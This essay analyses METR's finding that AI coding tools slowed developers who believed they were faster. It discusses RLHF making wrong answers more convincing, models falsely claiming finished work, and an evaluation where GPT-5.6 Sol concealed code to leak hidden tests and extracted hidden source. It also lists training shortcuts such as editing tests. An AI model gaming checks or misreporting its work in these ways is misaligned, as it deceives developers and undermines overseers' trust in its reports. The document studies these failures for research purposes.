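METR's evidence on effort is mixed. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and another that he "didn't really think about some of the problems". A third noticed no difference. METR also asked the developers to rate the effort of every issue from 1 to 5, but the paper's discussion of ease relies on comments like these. The ratings would allow a better test. If developers confused effort with time, those whose AI-allowed issues felt much easier should also have claimed the largest time savings, regardless of how long the work took.

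### Quick successes and scattered losses

Philipp Burckhardt, one of the two stdlib developers in the trial, guessed afterwards that AI had made him 20% to 30% faster. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, he accepts that he may have been wrong. He suggests that a developer remembers the agent that built a working tool in seconds and forgets the many small tasks of checking and correcting its mistakes, just as people overestimate the danger of flying because plane crashes are vivid and car crashes are routine.

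While working on his own issues, he needed a command for jq, a tool for extracting values from data files. He uses jq so rarely that he has to look up the syntax every time, so the agent saved him a few minutes by writing the command correctly. It also wrote one linter rule almost completely on the first try. On another rule, it repeatedly failed to fix a bug, and he kept prompting it when he should have thrown the code away.

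A hypothetical example shows how this could make a developer think AI saved her time when it slowed her down. She uses AI on ten issues that would each take an hour by hand. It saves 40 minutes on each of three issues, but failed prompts and small repairs add 25 minutes to each of the other seven. She has saved 120 minutes and lost 175, so the ten issues took about 9% longer. If she remembers all of the savings but only a quarter of the losses, she will think she saved 76 minutes, or about 13%.

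This is a sensible hypothesis that nobody has yet tested on these developers. Researchers could test it by asking for an estimate right after each issue and another at the end of the trial. If faulty memory explains the gap, the early answers should be more accurate than the late one. METR asked only once. Nate Rush told Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that METR's work "does not fully speak to" why the perception gap exists.

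Burckhardt also thinks that recording the screen and tracking time on one task forced developers to sit and watch the agent. That would help explain a slowdown, but not why developers believed they were faster. He also overstates the restriction, since METR let developers work as they normally would, and some worked on several issues at once. He concedes that other biases in the trial should have favoured AI, such as developers proposing tasks that suit it.

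### Preferring the tool anyway

Perhaps some developers knew or suspected that AI wasn't making them faster and used it because it made the work more pleasant. METR found that 11 of the 16 participants (69%) kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that they did so only because they misjudged their speed.

In a post that Davison quotes, Quentin Anthony, the participant who was faster with AI, compares the tool to a button with "a 1% chance of fixing everything". He asks whether one keeps pressing it, and says that pressing it is far more enjoyable than the gruelling alternative. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues describe an earlier usability study in which participants liked Copilot as a starting point even though it did not necessarily save them time.

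A preference for ease can explain why developers kept using AI, but it doesn't alone explain why they claimed to save time. Someone who knowingly accepts slower work for comfort should report being slower. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers which suggests that many programmers can distinguish comfort from speed. In the survey, 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, while around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they reported saving only 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 who reported saving over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied. These self-reported savings may be wrong, but satisfied users evidently do not always claim to have saved much time.

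The distinction also matters for METR's repeat trial. When developers refuse to work without AI, researchers can't tell from the refusal alone whether AI saves them a lot of time or they just dislike doing the tedious parts by hand.

The best supported of these explanations is that developers had a strong expectation and weak feedback. It accounts for the optimism of experts who never took part, the small change between the developers' two estimates, and the participants who underrated Copilot. Effort and selective memory may well have reinforced the expectation, and ease gave developers a reason not to question it.

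### Training that rewards approval

Unlike the explanations so far, learned performativity requires the AI's output to be misleading. On this account, developers thought the tools were helping because training had made the tools' output look more successful than it was.

For many requests, there is no automatic way to tell a good answer from a bad one, so companies train models on human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

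If the judges miss some errors, the model can earn a higher score in two ways. Let q be the chance that an answer is correct and m the chance that a judge approves an incorrect one. Suppose also that judges approve every correct answer. The approval rate is then

q + (1 − q)·m

If half the answers are correct (q = 0.5) and judges approve all of those plus 40% of the wrong ones (m = 0.4), they approve 70% of answers overall. Training could raise this to 80% by increasing the share of correct answers to two thirds. It could also reach 80% by keeping q at 0.5 and raising m to 0.6, for example through tidier formatting, more confident explanations or errors in places where judges rarely look. Both routes produce the same score, so the score can't steer training towards the first. The second raises the share of approved answers that are wrong from 29% to 38%. This can happen without anyone intending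 it and without the model aiming to deceive.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long texts or solved programming problems. Ordinary RLHF made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the text questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems.

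This showed that training models for human approval can produce misleading code under standard conditions, but METR's conditions were quite different. Its developers knew the code well, had far longer than the few minutes the judges were given with unfamiliar programs, and would have to keep working with the result.

By 2025, there was also evidence that models sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and reported that it often invented actions, such as running code on a laptop it did not have, and defended the inventions when questioned. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it acknowledged that reasoning models may learn to falsely claim they have completed a task, because this can earn reward in training. OpenAI reported that the rate of deceptive responses in a large sample of realistic ChatGPT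 conversations had fallen from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5.

OpenAI's figures come from measuring its own products, and they cover all kinds of conversation. A model's false claim that it completed a task can also have causes other than training on human approval. Transluce suggested that training on whether the final answer is correct could also be responsible, because it doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. Programs that score answers can also miss errors, as people can.

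These reports also concern OpenAI's models, while METR's participants mainly used Claude. The evidence shows that some leading models at about that time overstated how much they had completed, so this is a plausible factor. It doesn't show whether these developers lost much time as a result.

### Signs of deception in METR's trial

A developer may be misled into believing that a piece of code is correct or that using AI saves her time. Learned performativity is about the first belief, and METR's perception gap is about the second.

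A developer can misjudge her speed without being misled by the tool's output, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent makes ten obviously bad suggestions, and she spends three minutes requesting and dismissing each one. She has lost half an hour, though none of the suggestions fooled her. If she remembers only the eleventh suggestion, which worked, she will still overrate the tool. Alternatively, she might accept a subtly wrong fix, save an hour, and correctly believe she was faster.

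The timing of the beliefs also counts against deception as the main cause. The developers forecast a 24% saving before they had any output for the issues, and their estimate was slightly lower afterwards. The economists and machine-learning experts were even more optimistic without seeing any of that output. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the people who overestimated the chatbot's speed were making predictions without seeing an answer. Most of METR's developers had used language models before, so earlier outputs may have helped form their expectations, but any misleading would then have happened outside the trial, where METR couldn't observe it.

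The trial provides some evidence that the developers checked AI code closely instead of accepting it on trust. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of the AI code they used. They also rejected more than half of Cursor's suggestions and edited what they kept.

Developers who read AI output carefully are less likely to be misled by it, but it can still happen. Burckhardt compares the agent to an overconfident junior developer who makes "subtle mistakes that are hard to spot", and a person can read every line and still miss them. Some errors go unnoticed because the developer never looks at the change, not because it is convincing. METR's instructions to participants include a sample note about a developer who didn't notice Cursor editing a configuration file and had to spend 30 minutes on repairs.

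If convincing but faulty code had got past the developers, reviewers would probably have caught some of it and asked for more corrections. Work after review averaged 15 minutes per issue with AI allowed and 9 minutes without it, which is consistent with this explanation, but the difference is small and isn't statistically significant. Before any adjustment for difficulty, AI-allowed issues took about 34 minutes longer than the others, and most of that extra time came before anyone else had seen the code, with less than a fifth coming after review.

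That result is weaker evidence against deception than it may seem. The trial was too small to rule out a real difference in time spent after review. That measure also leaves out errors that nobody found, such as the covariance error in the pandas fix. Becker and colleagues also report that AI-allowed pull requests did not appear to be of lower quality, and that every developer reported submitting only high-quality work. But the survey asked developers to mark that statement true or false, and few maintainers would say it was false of their own work.

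A developer could also discover the problem herself, after wasting an hour on code that had looked right. This is perhaps the most likely form of performativity in the trial, and it would not show up in the time after review or the quality of the finished code. Anthony may be describing something similar. The Decoder reports his view that developers spend too long with models because they often feel tantalizingly close to a solution.

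But developers' feeling that they are close to finishing may be accurate. Burckhardt finds that agents easily complete the first 80% of many tasks, while the remaining 20%, with its edge cases and unwritten conventions, is hard. Similarly, in METR's early tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often implement the core of an issue but left out documentation or important tests. A developer who sees mostly correct code and expects to finish soon has underestimated the last part of the job. People made that mistake long before language models existed, and the agents' limited abilities are enough to explain it.

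The perception gap would probably have appeared even if every suggestion had looked exactly as good as it was, so the gap is not evidence that the outputs deceived anyone. The trial is still compatible with some deception, and Burckhardt's remark is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

### Data that would reveal deception

Some of the necessary data may already exist. The people who labelled METR's screen recordings marked whether a developer accepted or rejected each suggestion. Under their instructions, "rejected" covered both suggestions that developers turned down and suggestions they accepted but later undid. Only the second is a sign that the code looked better than it was. Researchers could use the recordings to separate the two and measure how much time passed between accepting a suggestion and giving up on it. Deception would become a more credible explanation if most of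 the wasted time followed an acceptance, and a less credible one if developers mostly turned bad code down on sight.

A new trial could ask developers how likely they think each suggestion is to be correct before they test it. If they answered 80% on average and only half of the suggestions worked, they would be overconfident, but the cause could be a general faith in AI. To test whether the presentation misled them, researchers could randomly remove the model's comments and summary from some suggestions, leaving the code unchanged. If developers then accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions but just as many of the right ones, that would show the presentation had misled them.

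Burckhardt proposes having experts review pull requests without knowing whether AI was used, and tracking review time, rounds of revision and how easy the code is to maintain. Hiding the origin is important because, in an eye-tracking experiment cited by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues, developers who knew that code came from a language model debugged it differently and under a higher mental workload. Blind reviewers could also search for errors that both the developer and the original reviewer had missed, and compare the number in each condition. More of these errors in the AI-allowed work would show that faulty code was getting through, though the reason might be that the code was long or the developer was tired.

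None of this would show that training is the cause. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign issues to two versions of a model that are equally good at the task, one of them trained further on human approval. Learned performativity predicts that developers would accept more wrong code from the approval-trained version and take longer to discover the errors. Companies that train the models are best placed to run this trial because they have the intermediate versions. The trial should also include agents that work unattended, since a developer who returns after an hour to a summary and a list of changes depends much more on the agent's account than one who watched it work.

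## Whether automatic checks on code predict real usefulness

Many people expect AI to be more dependable at programming than at most other work, because a computer can test a program. Applied to METR's slowdown, the argument has three steps:

1. Where a machine can check whether an attempt succeeded, training can reward real success instead of the appearance of success.
2. A machine can check code, by running tests on it.
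3. So when AI code disappoints, the model probably wasn't capable enough. When AI work disappoints in a field where success is hard to check, the cause may be learned performativity.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy argues that a model can in effect practise a task if it can start each attempt afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each one. He lists maths and code among the tasks where AI improves fastest and may surpass the best experts, and says that creative and strategic work lags.

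The third step has some support from heavy AI users. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one safety researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often oversold their work or claimed to have finished when they hadn't. This happened mainly on large or difficult tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks whose results a program could not easily check. The author warns that he uses AI for unusually hard tasks, so other users may see less of this behavior.

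The second step is the weakest. The pandas fix passed its checks but broke covariance, and we can't tell from one example how often tests miss something important.

### Fifteen attempts that nobody could merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, on 18 issues from the first trial, 15 from stdlib and three from another large project, Hypothesis. The issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR checked the agent's code with tests it could not see, which the human authors had written for their own solutions. One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The 26 tests for that issue check what the function does, but not whether it is documented.

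The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. Assuming a one-hour time horizon, the simplified formula from the section on capability predicts 43% for issues of this length. Judged by passing tests, then, these issues were about as hard for the model as METR's benchmark tasks of similar length.

METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts, each on a different issue, and judged that none was ready to merge.

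| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The human authors' tests were a good check on whether the code worked, catching 11 of the 12 attempts with a faulty core function. They were a worse check on whether the code was ready to merge, because four of the 15 attempts that weren't ready passed them.

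Four passing attempts are too few to show how often passing code is mergeable. Even if half of all passing attempts were mergeable, all four would be unmergeable about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

### What maintainers would merge

A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes from a real issue that somebody has already fixed. A model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a proposed change) that passes tests the model never sees. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the code still works.

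METR asked four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches covering 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They reviewed the patches on GitHub as usual, but without automatic checks running.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Review is evidently a noisy standard, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

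After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The adjustment is fair if maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches about as often as good human ones. But they may have recognized some of the human patches, because these were already in their projects. That could have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison.

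Maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more faults in core functionality among its passing patches. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. These figures are unstable because most of the problems are similar in length, but the difference is large.

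Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. But it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

### Tests that are wrong

A test can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of about 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark.

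In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the solution. For example, the tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. One such problem came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one of them.

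OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not. The parameter came from the release notes of Django, a web framework.

These errors make scores hard to interpret because a model can fail with correct code or pass because it remembers the answer. They also cast doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In METR's small check, the tests had rejected a mergeable patch on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit focused on problems that were difficult for a strong model, so it was likely to find more bad tests. Tests that are too strict can't explain why maintainers rejected patches that passed.

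OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated process with a final human judgement identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. Many of the tests were too strict, but others were too lax and could pass an incomplete fix. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated process.

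The best model on this benchmark had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, that model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Lax tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorized solutions could explain others.

### Cheating on the tests

An agent can also pass automatic checks by exploiting the scoring. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

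The model's estimated 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. The table's last column applies the same simplified formula as before to a task that takes a person a 40-hour week.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
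| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given | over 87% |

METR does not consider any of these horizons a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it thinks the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The high figure therefore probably reflects the scoring more than the model's ability.

This is a problem for the first step of the argument, because if a company trained a model with a scorer that missed such tricks, the training would reward them as much as legitimate solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several such shortcuts in software training, including finding the original pull request, changing the tests, and writing code that fits only the tests the agent can see. Developers can block some of these by removing the project's later history or locking the test files. But other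 shortcuts depend on how the agent looks for information while it works, so securing the environment beforehand cannot prevent them all. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the human solution on GitHub several times, and METR had to discard those runs.

Learned performativity is therefore possible in code too, where training can teach a model to satisfy the test suite used to grade its code. METR's result doesn't prove that this caused GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

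### From passing tests to saving time

Code can pass tests without meeting a project's standards, as METR's two comparisons show. Meeting those standards also doesn't guarantee that AI saved the developer time. In METR's first randomized trial, developers brought AI-allowed issues up to their projects' standards but took 19% longer than when AI was not allowed.

Even a merged change may not do what its description claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents wrote to make software run faster. Nine of them produced no significant gain or made the software slower on its main workload. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests never reached. In most cases, the tests merged with the fix also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

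Code that isn't ready to merge may still save a developer time. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes per attempt to make the 15 reviewed attempts mergeable, or 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests. The issues took the maintainers about 78 minutes on average. A developer who started from one of these unfinished attempts would save time if prompting the agent, waiting for it and understanding its code took less than about 36 minutes.

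That calculation is probably too favourable to the agent, because METR's staff estimated the repair times by comparing each attempt with the finished human solution, which a developer working on a new bug would not have. METR calls the estimates very rough. But they show why neither a merge rate of zero nor a high pass rate is enough to judge whether an agent saves time.

### Four observations that would separate the explanations

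Researchers could make four observations that would help to distinguish capability shortfall, learned performativity and workflow cost.

| Observation | Capability shortfall | Learned performativity | Workflow cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the flaws are | In the hardest parts, checked or not | In qualities that the judge in training did not check | No particular pattern |
| What happens when someone points out a flaw | The model often fails to repair it | The model can usually repair it | The model repairs it, but each round takes time |
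| Whether reviewers accept more of the wrong answers after further training | No rise | A rise | No rise |
| What happens to the slowdown if review costs nothing | Much of it remains, because failed work still needs redoing | It shrinks, because convincing errors no longer waste time | It shrinks by the time that review used to take |

Of METR's 15 attempts, 12 had faulty core functionality, 14 had too few tests, and 11 had formatting, linting or typing errors, so the flaws did not cluster in unchecked qualities. Looking only at the four attempts that passed would give a different impression, because tests remove most of the code that doesn't work and the remaining flaws are naturally of other kinds.

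Most attempts contained formatting errors, even though a linter can find many of them in seconds. This complicates the verifiability argument, because an easily checked quality is evidently not reliable unless training rewards it or the agent runs the check and acts on the result.

Clustering of flaws alone would not show that the work was made to look better than it is, either. Any reviewer can see missing documentation, so leaving it out doesn't make the work look better. Flaws in places where reviewers rarely look would be stronger evidence.

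According to Redwood Research, a model that has stopped early typically admits it at once if the user asks whether it followed all the instructions. This suggests that inability was not the only reason for the incomplete work. But a specific comment can also supply knowledge the model lacked, such as the reason for keeping an odd line of code.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by returning rejected patches to the model, some with only a general reminder to check the project's standards and others with the maintainer's comments. If the reminder is enough for the model to fix the patch, it already had the ability and the information. If only the comments work, it lacked information or missed the flaw. If neither works, it most likely lacks the ability.

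Wen and colleagues found that reviewers wrongly accepted more answers after a model was trained for human approval, including on programming problems whose solutions are definitely right or wrong. This happened even though the code could be checked, because the training rewarded approval instead. The third step of the argument therefore depends on how a company trained its model as well as on whether a check exists.

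Nobody has yet shown whether the same thing happens when tests provide the reward. Researchers could test this by showing reviewers wrong solutions from one model before and after training with tests as the only reward. If reviewers accepted more of the later solutions, that would be evidence against the first step even when no human judge is involved in training.

Researchers can't eliminate the work of reviewing AI suggestions, but they could have a second maintainer check each suggestion in advance and tell the developer whether it is good, and leave the second maintainer's time out of the measurement. Going by the recordings from METR's first trial, removing review and clean-up would shrink the slowdown but not eliminate it.

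That prediction assumes the developer would otherwise work the same way. In practice, she would also avoid testing bad suggestions and might give up on the tool sooner, so the slowdown could shrink further. Even if it disappeared, researchers still could not distinguish workflow overhead from performativity, because code also takes longer to review when it looks better than it is. They would need the data on false acceptances too.

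### Better tests and newer models

Defenders of the verifiability argument can accept these findings and reply that the tests were poor. They can argue that maintainers apply standards that someone can write down, and that with better checks, models could be rewarded in training for code that people want to merge.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build such checks at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and defined what they would require before merging a solution. The grading covers tests, formatting, unnecessary changes and code quality. An agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which would expose the useless tests that *Merged, Not Measured* found. A language model adapts the grading tests to each solution so that a good one isn't rejected over a function's name.

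Ordinary tests would miss a flaw in Claude Opus 4.8's solution to one task. All of the project's warnings were supposed to go through a single new function. The model used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would be split between two places. The solution fails the maintainer's criteria, although the program behaves correctly.

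In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These are weighted quality scores, with zero for any solution that fails an essential requirement, so they don't measure the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. Lu and colleagues also report 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, but this is a company's assessment of its own benchmark.

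Cheating may also become easier to control. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an updated benchmark that gives a score of zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 coding environments so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

Newer models may also narrow the gap. METR saw code quality improve between two Claude models released within months of each other. The Redwood Research author gives a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He thinks similar problems are very likely to persist on work that is very hard to check, and the verifiability argument implies the same difference.

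This is a good defence of the idea that people can train models to write better code, but it has two weaknesses. The first is the time it takes, since maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, or over 6,000 hours in total, and nobody will do that for an ordinary two-hour issue.

The other weakness is that some of the new checks now depend partly on how the work looks. FrontierCode uses a language model to grade qualities such as readability, and METR suggests that the remaining gap may depend on how well such judges can replace tests in training. But Redwood Research reports that agents' write-ups sometimes convince AI reviewers that unfinished work is complete, occasionally even when the reviewers are told to look for that exact form of cheating. Training on those judgements could bring back the incentive to make work look good, which automatic tests were supposed to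 remove.

The second step of the argument is easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that a machine can check some qualities of code. A lack of capability is then a reasonable first guess when code fails a sound test, but the argument doesn't support choosing lack of capability over performativity as the explanation when code passes and is still hard to maintain.

The most direct test of the defence would be to repeat the maintainer study with current models and let them revise their patches after review. METR had not listed such a study among its notes by mid-November 2026, so it remains unclear how far newer models have narrowed the gap between code that passes automatic checks and code that maintainers would merge.
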